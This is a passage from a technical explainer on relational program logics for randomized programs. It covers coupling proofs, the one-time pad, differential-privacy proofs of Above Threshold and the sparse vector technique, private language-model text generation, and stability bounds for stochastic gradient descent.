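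Larger proofs often change a program in small steps. The *transitivity rule* combines a comparison of programs 1 and 2 with a comparison of programs 2 and 3 to give a comparison of 1 and 3. According to Hsu, some cryptographic proofs chain dozens of these steps, ending with a program that is obviously secure, such as one that returns a random number.

### Hiding a secret with a random key

The one-time pad, a classic method of encryption, has a proof that depends entirely on choosing the right matching. For a secret bit m, the program is:

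```
k ←$ {0, 1}
c ←  k ⊕ m
return c
```

⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone who knows the key k can recover the secret m, because k ⊕ c = m. To show that c alone reveals nothing, we compare two runs with different secrets and prove c⟨1⟩ = c⟨2⟩. The lecture slides *prhl noninterference* state the claim this way.

If we give both runs the same key, the outputs differ. So we match each key k in run A with the opposite key in run B. Changing both the key and the secret leaves c as it was, so the outputs are equal. One formula also covers the case where the secrets are equal:

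f(k) = k ⊕ m⟨1⟩ ⊕ m⟨2⟩

For a message of n bits, we apply the formula to each bit, and f is then a bijection on the 2ⁿ possible keys.

Hsu compares the encryption program with one that ignores the secret and returns a fair coin flip. This also proves that the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The proof shows why a program should not use a key twice. Suppose the program encrypts two secret bits with the same key k, and only the first secret differs between the runs. Making the first outputs equal requires matching opposite keys, while making the second outputs equal requires matching equal keys, so no matching works for both. The claim that the two runs give the same distribution is in fact false, because anyone who combines the two outputs with ⊕ learns whether the two secrets are equal.

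### One program that simulates both runs

A pRHL proof contains instructions for building a coupling. *Coupling Proofs are Probabilistic Product Programs* (Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues, 2016) turns these instructions into a program. This *product program* keeps two copies of every variable, one for each run, and outputs a pair drawn from the coupling. Where the original programs each make a random draw, the product program draws once for run A and computes run B's value from that draw.

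Their programming language doesn't include calls to unknown procedures, but the idea extends easily to the harness:

```
s⟨1⟩      ←$ Shuffles
s⟨2⟩      ←  f(s⟨1⟩)
shown⟨1⟩  ←  arrange(opts⟨1⟩, s⟨1⟩)
shown⟨2⟩  ←  arrange(opts⟨2⟩, s⟨2⟩)
prompt⟨1⟩ ←  layout(question⟨1⟩, shown⟨1⟩)
prompt⟨2⟩ ←  layout(question⟨2⟩, shown⟨2⟩)
reply⟨1⟩  ←  Model(prompt⟨1⟩)
reply⟨2⟩  ←  reply⟨1⟩
answer⟨1⟩ ←  lookup(reply⟨1⟩, shown⟨1⟩)
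answer⟨2⟩ ←  lookup(reply⟨2⟩, shown⟨2⟩)
```

It calls the model only once. If we ignore everything tagged ⟨2⟩, we get an ordinary run of the harness on the first file. The values tagged ⟨2⟩, taken alone, have the same distribution as an ordinary run on the second file, because f(s⟨1⟩) is itself a uniformly random shuffle and the copied reply has the right distribution for an identical prompt. The main point of this construction is to coordinate random draws, which the product of two neural network copies in the first section doesn't have.

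Product programs are useful when the outputs are only sometimes equal. In the earlier example of two walkers who mirror each other until they meet, we can use pRHL to prove that their positions are equal once the first walker has reached the midpoint, but not to calculate how likely that is. The product is a single random program, so we can calculate this probability with methods for single programs. For walkers who start two steps apart, the probability that they haven't met, which bounds the total variation distance, is about 25% after 10 steps and 8% after 100.

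Two proofs of the same judgment can match the draws differently and so give different products, one of which may yield a better bound. Hsu notes that the transitivity rule was an exception among the proof rules in 2017, because nobody knew how to combine the products of two comparisons into a product for the third.

### When the draws do not line up

The rules work best when each random draw in one program corresponds to a draw in the other. Avanzini and colleagues call this requirement *randomness alignment*, and show that it prevents pRHL from proving some very simple facts. In their first example, one program draws a pair of bits in a single step, and the other draws two bits one after the other and then pairs them. Both programs produce each of the four pairs with probability 1/4.

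A coupling obviously exists, but we can't build it with these rules. The sampling rule can't match the single draw with the first bit, because the draw has four possible values and the bit has two. The one-sided rules would require the two results to be equal for every pair the first program might draw and every two bits the second might draw, but the results aren't always equal.

The second example compares a program that draws repeatedly until it gets an acceptable value with one that draws directly from the acceptable values. Rolling a die until it shows something other than 6 is equivalent to choosing a number from 1 to 5 at random. But the first program may need any number of draws, while the second makes exactly one.

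This matters for the harness, because shuffling functions don't usually make one draw from 24 possibilities. A common method picks the first option from four, the second from the remaining three and the third from the remaining two. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 equally likely orders, but pRHL's rules can't directly show that this method is equivalent to line 1 of our program. The claim about file order doesn't depend on that equivalence. Both runs use the same function, so we can match each pick in run A with the pick of the same option in run B. After every pick, both runs have chosen the same options and have the same ones left.

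A proof can sometimes match the draws by first rewriting one of the programs. In the loan example from the first section, run A approves with probability 0.6 and run B with probability 0.5, so no bijection between the two decisions preserves probability. A rule in Barthe and colleagues' 2015 paper splits a biased coin flip into two. We can use it to rewrite run B's decision as a flip that succeeds with probability 0.6, followed by one that succeeds with probability 5/6, with approval only if both succeed. The product of these probabilities is 0.5, so run B's approval probability is unchanged. We then match run B's first flip with run A's decision and treat the second flip as a one-sided step. Run B therefore approves only if run A does, and the runs agree 90% of the time, as they did when they shared a random number.

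Other rewriting rules swap two neighbouring steps that don't affect each other, or split one loop into two. Programs that draw the same value at very different times are harder to compare. For example, one harness might shuffle the options for every question at the start, while another uses *lazy sampling*, shuffling each question's options only when an agent opens it. *A Direct Lazy Sampling Proof Technique in Probabilistic Relational Hoare Logic* (2023) gives two reasons these proofs are difficult. A stored value carries no record of whether it was drawn at random, and the unknown procedure, here the agent, can make its calls in any order and any number of times.

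EasyCrypt has extra techniques for moving draws and for replacing a piece of code with a single draw from the distribution it produces. Avanzini and colleagues point out that some true judgments still can't be proved with these techniques. Their logic, eRHL, removes this limitation for programs that end with probability 1 by working with expected values.

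## Proving near-equality with a privacy budget

The shuffling proof worked because both runs could send the model the same prompt. A hospital that publishes statistics about its patients can't do the same. If each statistic had to stay exactly equal after every small change to the records, it couldn't depend on the records at all, as in the income example. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much a statistic can depend on any one record.

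It uses the combined bound from earlier. A program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent databases and every event E,

P_A(E) ≤ e^ε · P_B(E) + δ

where run A uses one database and run B the other, in either order. Here, two databases are adjacent if one of them has a single extra record. If δ = 0, we call the program ε-differentially private.

### Approximate couplings

Suppose the hospital adds random noise to the number of patients with diabetes before publishing it. The true number is 10 in run A and 11 in run B. The noisy number comes from the *discrete Laplace distribution*, written Laplace(ε, m), which gives each whole number v a probability proportional to e^(−ε|v − m|), where m is the true number. If ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), the probability is 1/3 at m and halves with each step away from it:

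| Published number | Run A (true number 10) | Run B (true number 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Every output is exactly twice as likely in one run as in the other. Since e^ε = 2, publishing the noisy number is ε-differentially private.

No ordinary coupling can make the two outputs always equal, because the distributions differ. An approximate coupling gets round this by using two joint distributions instead of one. In the definition used by Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, an (ε, δ)-approximate coupling for an output relation Ψ consists of joint distributions μ_L and μ_R such that:

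- the first half of μ_L is run A's output distribution, and the second half of μ_R is run B's;
- both give probability only to pairs that satisfy Ψ;
- for every set S of pairs, μ_L(S) ≤ e^ε · μ_R(S) + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, μ_L and μ_R must be identical, and we have an ordinary coupling again.

When Ψ is equality, such a coupling exists exactly when the privacy condition holds. Suppose we have the coupling. Then P_A(E) is the probability μ_L gives to the pairs whose first output is in E. Because the two outputs in each pair are equal, these are also the pairs whose second output is in E, and μ_R gives them probability P_B(E). The last condition in the list then gives P_A(E) ≤ e^ε · P_B(E) + δ. Conversely, if the privacy condition holds, we can build the coupling by letting μ_L give each pair (v, v) the probability of v in run A and μ_R give it the probability of v in run B. In the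 diabetes example, these probabilities are the two columns of the table.

### Paying at the random draws

A judgment in apRHL has the form

c₁ ~⟨ε, δ⟩ c₂ : Φ ⟹ Ψ

An apRHL judgment means the same as a pRHL judgment, except that the coupling for Ψ only has to be (ε, δ)-approximate. Barthe, Koepf and colleagues built an early system of this kind on the proof assistant Coq and used it to produce the first machine-checked privacy proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise (*Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*).

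Most of the exact rules carry over, with ε and δ kept as running totals. Assignments add nothing to either total. The sequence rule adds the values for the two parts, and the loop rule adds the values for each iteration. Weakening can increase ε and δ but cannot reduce them. The program therefore uses its *privacy budget* only when it draws random values.

Suppose run A draws from Laplace(ε, m) and run B from Laplace(ε, m′), and we want run B's value to be exactly k higher. We match each value v in run A with v + k in run B. The ratio of their probabilities is

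e^(−ε|v − m|) / e^(−ε|v + k − m′|) = e^(ε(|v + k − m′| − |v − m|))

By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two absolute values is at most |m + k − m′|. The matching therefore costs ε · |m + k − m′|. This is the *Laplace-shift* rule of Clutch-DP, the logic that Haselwarter and colleagues published in 2026. With ε = ln 2, it gives these prices:

| True numbers in A and B | What we want | Cost | Largest ratio |
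|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | Equal values | ε | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | B's value one higher | 0 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | B's value one higher | ε | 2 |
| 11 and 10 | B's value one higher | 2ε | 4 |

The second row uses none of the privacy budget because we give both runs the same noise, which leaves the values as far apart as the true numbers were. Until 2016, apRHL had only the rule for the first row, which uses some of the budget to make two values equal. That was enough for proofs that add up the budget used by separate private steps. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues added the other cases, and say they had long thought this kind of proof couldn't handle the algorithm described next. Their rules still don't cover every private program. For example, they can't prove that the coin-flip survey from earlier is private.

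### Above Threshold

Suppose the hospital wants to know when a symptom becomes unusually common. An analyst asks about one symptom after another, and the system reports whether the number of patients who have it reaches a threshold T. The *Above Threshold* algorithm does this as follows:

```
1  T̂ ←$ Laplace(ε/2, T)
2  for each query q:
3      x ←  q(database)
4      y ←$ Laplace(ε/4, x)
5      if y ≥ T̂: answer "above" and stop
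6      otherwise: answer "below"
```

Each query must be *1-sensitive*, meaning that one extra record changes the true answer x by at most 1. Patient counts satisfy this. A smaller first argument to Laplace means more noise. At ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the algorithm is reliable only for counts well away from T.

The obvious proof makes every noisy count equal in the two runs. Both runs have the same T, so we can make the noisy thresholds equal without using any of the privacy budget. But the true counts can differ by 1, so each query uses ε/4. At ε = 1, 1,000 queries use 250, and a guarantee with a factor of e^250 is worthless. *LightDP* (2016) points out that if nothing limits the number of queries, adding up these amounts gives no finite ε.

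Yet the algorithm is ε-differentially private however many queries it answers. The obvious proof uses privacy budget to make the noisy counts equal in the two runs, but the algorithm never publishes those counts. It publishes only "above" or "below" for each query, so the proof only has to make those answers equal.

Giving the counts the same noise in both runs uses none of the privacy budget and keeps the noisy counts within 1 of each other. However, run A's noisy count can still fall just short of the threshold when run B's just reaches it. Raising run B's threshold by one prevents this, because if y < T̂, then y′ ≤ y + 1 < T̂ + 1. But then run A's count can reach its threshold while run B's misses the higher one, and preventing that uses some of the budget. This mismatch matters only when the answer is "above", which the algorithm gives at most once.

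The Clutch-DP proof turns this idea into two payments:

1. Spend half the budget to force the noisy thresholds one apart, so that T̂′ = T̂ + 1. Both are drawn around the same T with parameter ε/2, so by the third row of the table this costs ε/2.
2. For each query, use the remaining ε/2 to apply the *Laplace-choice* rule to the noisy counts. The rule leaves only two cases. Either y ≥ T̂ and y′ ≥ T̂′, in which case both runs answer "above" and the money is gone, or y < T̂ and y′ < T̂′, in which case both answer "below" and the proof gets its ε/2 back for the next query.

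The answers are equal in both cases, and the total cost never exceeds ε.

The choice rule picks one of two matchings based on run A's noisy count y. If y < T̂, we use the same noise in both runs, which uses none of the privacy budget. If y ≥ T̂, we set y′ = y + 1. The true counts may differ by 1 in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the table, so this uses up to 2 × ε/4 = ε/2 of the budget.

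A proof usually can't choose its matching based on the draw, because it might then use the same part of run B's distribution twice. That can't happen here, because the matching that uses no privacy budget covers only values of y′ below T̂ + 1, and the one that uses some covers only values from T̂ + 1 upwards. Haselwarter and colleagues prove a general theorem that allows the choice to depend on the draw when the two matchings can't overlap in this way. The total ε is then the larger of the two matchings' ε values instead of their sum, although their δ values still add up.

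We can check how much of the privacy budget each answer uses with the noise from the diabetes example. Suppose the true count is 50 in run A and 49 in run B, and the noisy thresholds are 51 and 52. Run A answers "above" with probability 1/3 and run B with probability 1/12, so the ratio is 4, as in the last row of the table. Run A answers "below" with probability 2/3 and run B with probability 11/12. The condition P_A(E) ≤ e^ε · P_B(E) only limits how far run A's probability can exceed run B's. Since run A's probability of "below" is lower, that answer uses none of the budget, even if it occurs a thousand times in a row.

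"Below" is more likely in run B here, and that gap would grow over many queries. The privacy condition must also hold in the other direction, which we can prove with a different coupling that gives run A the higher threshold.

Barthe and colleagues had already proved the algorithm private in 2016 by considering one possible result at a time. For example, to show that the algorithm is about as likely to stop at the seventh query in both runs, we can spend privacy budget on that query and use the same noise for all the others. With the choice rule, the proof doesn't have to fix the stopping point in advance.

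### The sparse vector technique and its faulty proofs

The *sparse vector technique* finds several large counts instead of one. Its simplest version restarts Above Threshold after each "above" answer and stops after N such answers. This uses Nε of the privacy budget, and "below" answers still use none.

In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) compared six versions of the technique, including their own, and found that four did not provide the privacy their inventors had claimed. Three of those four are not differentially private for any finite ε.

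The easiest failure to see is in a 2014 version that added noise to the threshold but not to the counts, and did not limit the number of "above" answers. Suppose the threshold is 0, and two queries have true answers 0 and 1 in one database, and 1 and 0 in an adjacent one. With the first database, the algorithm can answer "below, above" because the noisy threshold may land between 0 and 1. With the second, it can't give those answers, because the noisy threshold would have to be both above 1 and no higher than 0. Anyone who sees "below, above" therefore knows for certain which of the two databases the algorithm used.

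If all the answers are "below", raising run B's threshold by one makes them match run A's without using any privacy budget on the individual answers. If all are "above", lowering it by one does the same. The faulty proofs of this version and two others used both facts for a mixed series of answers, but a coupling can't move the same threshold up and down at once.

The algorithm in Roth's 2011 lecture notes had a different mistake. It published the noisy count behind each "above" answer. A published count has to be equal in both runs, so we can no longer shift run B's count up by one. If the count equals T̂ in run A, the same count is below the threshold of T̂ + 1 in run B. Lyu and colleagues describe the problem as a leak. Anyone who sees a published count learns that the threshold is no higher than that count, and once the threshold has leaked, "below" answers also use up privacy budget.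 Their own algorithm can publish counts safely because it draws fresh noise for them and sets aside a separate part of the budget.

The remaining faulty version searched for items that often occur together and used the same amount of noise however many "above" answers it allowed. For this use, Lyu and colleagues could guarantee only (1 + 3c)/4 times the stated ε, where c is the number of "above" answers. The original experiments used values of c from 50 to 400, and at c = 50 the guarantee is about 38 times the stated ε.

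Refutations can be wrong too. The first paper to identify some of these errors gave an incorrect proof that the algorithms weren't private. Lyu and colleagues realised this when they saw that the same argument would also show that their own algorithm wasn't private, although they had proved that it was.

Restarting Above Threshold also reduces accuracy somewhat, because it draws a new noisy threshold each time. Lyu and colleagues show that the whole series can use one noisy threshold, with less noise. A single round of this version isn't private, so we can't add up the privacy losses of the rounds. Hsu proves the version private with a coupling that counts ε/2 for the threshold only once. If all the queries are known in advance, Lyu and colleagues recommend the exponential mechanism instead. It picks counts at random, with larger counts more likely, and was more accurate in their experiments.

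### Budgets that a program can carry around

In apRHL, a judgment about a piece of code is labeled with its privacy loss. Clutch-DP instead treats the privacy budget as a resource that the proof owns. It is a *separation logic*, a kind of logic that tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, so that one part can't change another's data unnoticed. Clutch-DP tracks *privacy credits* in the same way. A proof can split them, pass them to a function or save them for later, but can't use them twice.

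For Above Threshold, the proof puts the second half of the budget into a token. Asking a query requires the token, and a "below" answer returns it. Someone who builds a larger program with the algorithm can rely on this description without repeating the argument about noise. The analyst can also choose each query after seeing the previous answers. Haselwarter and colleagues use only this description to prove that the sparse vector technique is private. Their program stores the current Above Threshold function in memory and replaces it with a new one after each "above" answer. apRHL has a special rule for interactive queries, but its programming language doesn't allow stored functions like this.

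Practical privacy software often relies on a *privacy filter*, which records how much budget remains and blocks any computation that would exceed it. Suppose an analyst makes a rough count for each of 100 symptoms, using 0.01 units of budget per count, and a precise count, using 0.1 units, only for the symptoms that look common. If we had to fix the amount in advance, we would have to assume 100 precise counts and a total of 11 units. If only five symptoms look common, the analysis uses 1.5 units, so a filter with a budget of 2 would let all of it run. Throughout the proof that the filter works, the credits it owns equal the number stored in the program's memory.

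Clutch-DP can also handle a cache that saves each noisy answer and returns it when the same query comes up again. The privacy budget used then depends on the number of different queries, so asking the same query 50 times uses no more than asking it once. This is difficult to express if the amount each call uses is a fixed label on the code, because a call uses budget only when its query is new.

Haselwarter and colleagues checked all of these proofs in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). They also checked that the logic's rules, including the choice rule, are correct. This matters because a faulty rule can let a proof checker accept a false claim. While working on their examples, they found a bug in the Laplace rule of an EasyCrypt variant that supports apRHL, and a user-contributed proof had accidentally relied on the bug. EasyCrypt's users have to trust its apRHL rules because nobody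 has derived them inside a proof assistant.

The checked proofs are about programs written in a small model language. The published files include versions in OCaml, an ordinary programming language, but Haselwarter and colleagues don't claim a formal connection between these and the verified programs. The model language also has exact Laplace noise built in, while real software has to generate it. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) covers that step by proving in Lean, another proof assistant, that an efficient sampler produces the right distribution.

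Clutch-DP's guarantee doesn't cover leaks through whether a program finishes, unless a separate proof shows that the program always finishes. The logic also has no advanced composition theorem and no rules for Gaussian noise. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) gives an automatic way to check differential privacy for small programs that use Gaussian noise and have no loops.

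### Private text from language models

A language model that writes about sensitive documents can often predict the next word without them. The sparse vector technique lets it use privacy budget only for the words it can't predict that way. This approach is a form of *private prediction*, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes as protecting the text that a model produces instead of the model's weights.

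*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions using a collection of private documents. It gives different documents to several copies of a model, which vote on each token (a word or part of a word), and it picks the winner with some added noise. In the first version, every token used some of the privacy budget. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, that version ran out of budget after writing "The Great Gatsby is a". The improved version also asks a copy of the model that sees no documents, and uses Above Threshold to check whether the votes mostly agree with that copy. If they do, the system outputs that copy's token without using any of the budget.

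The improved system beat a model without documents at a total ε of about 10, which is a weak guarantee. By the conversion given earlier, ε = 10 would allow an observer to tell which of two adjacent collections the system used with up to 99.995% accuracy, although the real leak may be far smaller. The theorem also assumes that the model never saw the private documents in training, and it covers only one question, so the budget has to grow if a user asks more.

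In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) at Google used the technique to generate artificial examples that resemble private ones. Their system runs a model on a batch of prompts, each containing a private example, and averages the probabilities for the next token. It then compares this average with the probabilities from a public prompt. If the noisy difference is below a noisy threshold, the system draws the token from the public probabilities and uses no privacy budget. Otherwise, it draws the token from the private average and uses some of the budget.

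The proof requires a bound on how much one private example can affect the comparison, which can be found without analyzing the neural network. Whatever the network does, its probabilities for one prompt add up to 1, so adding a prompt to the batch changes the measured difference by at most 1/s. For private tokens, the system also limits each prompt's influence by clipping the network's token scores. With the settings that Amin and colleagues found to work well, including batches of 250, each private token uses ε = 0.04 of the privacy budget.

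The savings were largest for text with a rigid format, where as few as 20% of the tokens had to be private. In a test on film records at ε = 1, adding the sparse vector technique raised the number of records the system could generate from about 94 to 893. The share of records in a valid format rose from 80.6% to 95.5%.

Both papers prove privacy by hand and cite the known theorem for Above Threshold, and neither reports a machine-checked proof. The Google system's code also differs from its proof. The proof assumes that each prompt's batch depends only on that prompt, so one extra prompt affects one batch. The code instead shuffles prompts into batches of fixed size, where an extra prompt can push others into different batches. Amin and colleagues disclose this difference but had not released the code, so outsiders couldn't check how much it matters.

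Clutch-DP's proof of Above Threshold fits the comparison step well, since each comparison depends on the text generated so far. It doesn't cover the rest of the argument, because Amin and colleagues add up privacy loss with zero-concentrated differential privacy, a different measure that gives tighter totals over many tokens. The Lean project supports that measure, but its version of the sparse vector technique isn't interactive.

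## Bounding the average difference, with training as the example

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any output can change. For many claims about training, how much the output itself changes matters more. If a company replaces one record in its training data and trains again, the new model's weights may differ slightly from the old ones, and a useful guarantee would bound the average difference between them.

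### The smallest average distance

Suppose run A gives a risk score of 3 or 5 with equal probability, and run B gives 4 or 6. The average distance between the paired scores depends on the coupling:

| Coupling | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 3 with 4, 5 with 6 | 1 |
| Independent | 1.5 |
| 3 with 6, 5 with 4 | 2 |

The *Kantorovich distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that any coupling achieves. Here it is 1, because the mean scores are 4 and 5, and the average distance cannot be less than the difference between the means. Each coupling gives an upper bound, just as it does for total variation distance. If we count equal outputs as 0 apart and any two different outputs as 1 apart, the Kantorovich distance is the total variation distance.

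### Carrying a number backwards

In pRHL, we started from the output relation and worked back through the code. To bound an average, we do the same with a number. Take this update to a score:

```
1  r     ←$ {0, 1}
2  score ←  score/2 + r
```

We want to bound |score⟨1⟩ − score⟨2⟩| at the end. In terms of the values before line 2, this difference is |score⟨1⟩/2 + r⟨1⟩ − score⟨2⟩/2 − r⟨2⟩|. For line 1, we choose a coupling and average over the matched pairs. If both runs draw the same r, the average is |score⟨1⟩ − score⟨2⟩|/2, so the update halves the gap. If we match 0 with 1 instead, the average is at least 1, even when the scores start out equal.

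*A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) gives rules for bounding the average difference between two runs of a whole program. An if-statement gets the value infinity when the two runs take different branches. For a loop, we need an invariant, which here is a number that doesn't increase on average during a pass.

An earlier logic, EpRHL, keeps the true-or-false conditions of pRHL and adds a distance before and after the program. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) uses a function f(z) = az + b to record how the average distance changes. For the update above, f(z) = z/2. If a later step can add 3 to the gap, the two steps together have f(z) = z/2 + 3. eRHL uses a single number for both the conditions and the distance, with infinity marking pairs that violate a condition.

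Building a coupling step by step can give a bound that is too high, even with the best coupling at every step. Aguirre and colleagues give an example in which one run flips a coin for x and then one for y, while the other flips for y first. Both runs end with two fair coin flips, so the true distance is zero. But a step-by-step coupling has to match the flip for x in one run with the flip for y in the other, so the final pairs (x, y) differ at least half the time.

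### Two training runs that differ in one example

Stochastic gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. It repeatedly picks a random training example and calculates the *gradient*, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss on that example fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the other way. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and we assume it lies between 0 and 1. With n examples in a training set S, T steps and step size α, the program is:

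```
1  w ← w₀
2  repeat T times:
3      i ←$ {1, ..., n}
4      w ← w − α · gradient(S[i], w)
5  return w
```

We compare two runs whose training sets differ only in example j. The proof, which Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer published in 2016, makes these assumptions about the loss on every example:

- It is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss by at most L·d. No gradient is then longer than L.
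- It is *β-smooth*, meaning that moving the weights by d changes the gradient by at most β·d.
- It is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

The step size α must also be at most 2/β.

We couple the runs by having both pick the same index i at each step. With probability 1 − 1/n, this isn't j, so both runs use the same example. Let u be the difference between the two runs' weights, and v the difference between their gradients. After the step, the squared gap is

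‖u − αv‖² = ‖u‖² − 2α(u·v) + α²‖v‖²

For a convex, β-smooth loss, u·v is at least ‖v‖²/β. The new squared gap is therefore at most ‖u‖² − α(2/β − α)‖v‖², which is no more than ‖u‖² because α ≤ 2/β. The loss βw²/2, with a single weight w, shows why α must be limited. Each step multiplies the gap by |1 − αβ|, which is at most 1 exactly when 0 ≤ α ≤ 2/β.

With probability 1/n, both runs pick j and use different examples. Each run moves its weights by at most αL, so the gap grows by at most 2αL. Averaging over the two cases shows that one step increases the expected gap by at most 2αL/n.

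For the whole loop, Aguirre and colleagues use an invariant that, with a constant step size, is

‖w⟨1⟩ − w⟨2⟩‖ + (2αL/n) × (steps remaining)

On average, each step adds at most 2αL/n to the first term and subtracts the same amount from the second. The invariant starts at 2αLT/n, because the weights are equal and T steps remain. When no steps remain, it equals the gap between the weights, so the expected final gap is at most 2αLT/n.

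With α = 0.01, L = 1, 10,000 steps and 50,000 examples, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 / 50,000 = 0.004. If the runs picked their examples independently, they would use different examples at almost every step, and the same reasoning would give a bound of about 200, which is 50,000 times larger.

The gap varies a lot across matched runs. In about 82% of them, neither run ever picks example j, so the final weights are identical. In the other 18%, the gap can be several times larger than 0.004. The bound therefore can't replace differential privacy, because the exact weights might still reveal which training set the company used.

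### What the bound says about new data

Because the loss is L-Lipschitz, the expected loss on any example differs between the two runs by at most 2αL²T/n, which is also 0.004 here. This property is called *uniform stability*, and it limits overfitting.

If we replace one training example with a new one from the same source, the original example is unseen data for the model trained on the changed set. Stability implies that the model's expected loss on that example is within 0.004 of what it would have been if the example had stayed in the training set. This is true of every training example, so the average loss on new data is within 0.004 of the average loss on the training data. If the model's expected training loss is 0.100, its expected loss on new data is at most 0.104.

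The bound does not show that the training loss is low, since a program that ignores its data and returns w₀ is perfectly stable. The guarantee also weakens as training continues. Ten thousand steps is a fifth of a pass through 50,000 examples. After k passes, T = kn and the bound on the loss becomes 2αL²k, however large the training set is. With the numbers above, it grows by 0.02 per pass, so after 50 passes it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

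Most training code shuffles the data and goes through it in the shuffled order instead of picking each example at random. The coupling then gives both runs the same shuffle, and they reach example j exactly once per pass. The bound after k passes is the same, but it holds for every matched pair of runs, not only on average.

### Why deep networks are harder

The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the gap can grow even when both runs use the same example. Two runs on opposite sides of a local maximum of the loss will move away from each other. In the worst case, a step multiplies the gap by 1 + αβ. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the gap can then grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps.

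The coupling still gives a bound, whatever the shape of the loss. The weights are identical unless the runs pick example j, so the expected losses differ by at most 0.18 after 10,000 steps and at most 0.63 after a full pass.

Hardt and his co-authors get a better bound by splitting the training in two, as Barthe, Espitau and colleagues explain. Early on, the runs probably haven't picked j, so their weights are still equal. Later, the steps are so small that a new gap can't grow much, provided the step size shrinks rapidly. For example, suppose step t has size 1/t, with L = β = 1 and the same numbers of steps and examples. The probability that the runs pick j in the first 100 steps is at most 0.002. If they do, their losses can differ by at most 1. If they don't, their weights are still equal after step 100, and the expected gap at the end is at most about 0.004. The expected losses therefore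 differ by at most about 0.006, compared with a bound of 0.0004 for a convex loss and the same steps.

To verify this version, Barthe and colleagues had to add a rule to EpRHL for joining the two parts, because whether the weights are still equal depends on both runs.

Few developers train deep networks with steps that shrink this fast. Many networks also use activation functions with a sharp corner, such as ReLU, so their loss isn't smooth and the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

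### Machine-checked proofs in Liquid Haskell

Barthe, Espitau and colleagues checked their main EpRHL examples in an extension of EasyCrypt, where programs are written in a small model language. In *Safe Couplings*, Vasilenko, Vazou and Barthe (2022) verified runnable programs written in Haskell, an ordinary programming language. They used Liquid Haskell, a tool that checks logical conditions attached to Haskell types.

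One of their programs is TD(0), a form of *temporal-difference learning*. It estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state of its environment. In each pass, it goes through the states, draws a reward r and a next state j for each state i, and updates its estimate:

V[i] ← (1 − α)V[i] + α(r + γV[j])

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To show that the initial guesses stop mattering, we start two runs with different guesses and give them the same rewards and next states. The rewards cancel when we subtract one run's estimate from the other's. If corresponding estimates differ by at most d before a pass, they differ by at most (1 − α + αγ)d after it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each pass multiplies the largest gap by at most 0.99, so less than 1% of the original gap remains after 500 passes.

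The gap shrinks in every matched pair of runs, so an ordinary coupling is enough, although Vasilenko and colleagues had expected to need a proof about averages. Stochastic gradient descent does need a proof about averages, because the gap grows in the rare steps where the runs pick the differing example.

| | TD(0) | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of program code | 31 | 22 |
| Lines of proof | 128 | 251 |
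| Checking time on a laptop-class processor | 24 seconds | 51 seconds |

These figures make the gradient descent proof look broader than it is. The program has only one weight, and the proof ignores rounding because Liquid Haskell treats the program's numbers as exact. Vasilenko and colleagues also assume the two key facts about the update step instead of deriving them from convexity and smoothness.

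As printed, those assumptions are too strong. One is that an update on the same example leaves the gap exactly as it was. The other is that updates on two examples increase the gap by exactly 2αL, even if the two examples are the same. In that case the assumptions contradict each other unless α or L is zero, so any conclusion would follow from them. Changing "exactly" to "at most" in both removes the contradiction, and the coupling argument needs only these weaker versions.

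### How eRHL avoids matching the draws

The logics described so far work best when the two runs make their random draws in step, the restriction that earlier prevented pRHL from proving that one draw of two bits is equivalent to two draws of one bit. eRHL has a way around this. For an event E, consider a number that counts 1 if run A's output is in E, plus 1 if run B's output is *not* in E. Its average is

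P_A(E) + 1 − P_B(E)

If the probability that run A's output is in E plus the probability that run B's output is not in E is at most 1 for every set of outputs E, the two distributions are equal. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages under any coupling, so we can work through run A's code alone and then run B's, however many draws each one makes. In the example with two bits, if E contains only the output (0, 1), run A produces it with probability 1/4 and run B produces something else with probability 3/4, so the sum is 1.

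For an output relation R other than equality, we replace "not in E" with "not in R(E)", where R(E) contains every output that R relates to some output in E. By Strassen's theorem, a coupling whose output pairs all satisfy R exists exactly when the average is at most 1 for every E. Avanzini and colleagues use this to show that eRHL can prove every valid pRHL judgment about programs that end with probability 1.

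The same idea covers randomised response, the coin-flip survey that apRHL can't prove private. apRHL has rules for adding standard kinds of noise and for adding up privacy losses, but none for a program that flips a coin to decide whether to tell the truth. In eRHL, we give the second part of the sum a weight of e^ε and show that the average is at most e^ε. Suppose the true answer is yes in run A and no in run B, and E is the answer "yes". Run A says yes with probability 3/4, and run B says no with probability 3/4. We need

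3/4 + (3/4)e^ε ≤ e^ε

which is true exactly when e^ε is at least 3. The other cases require nothing more, so eRHL gives the same ε = ln 3 as the direct calculation earlier.

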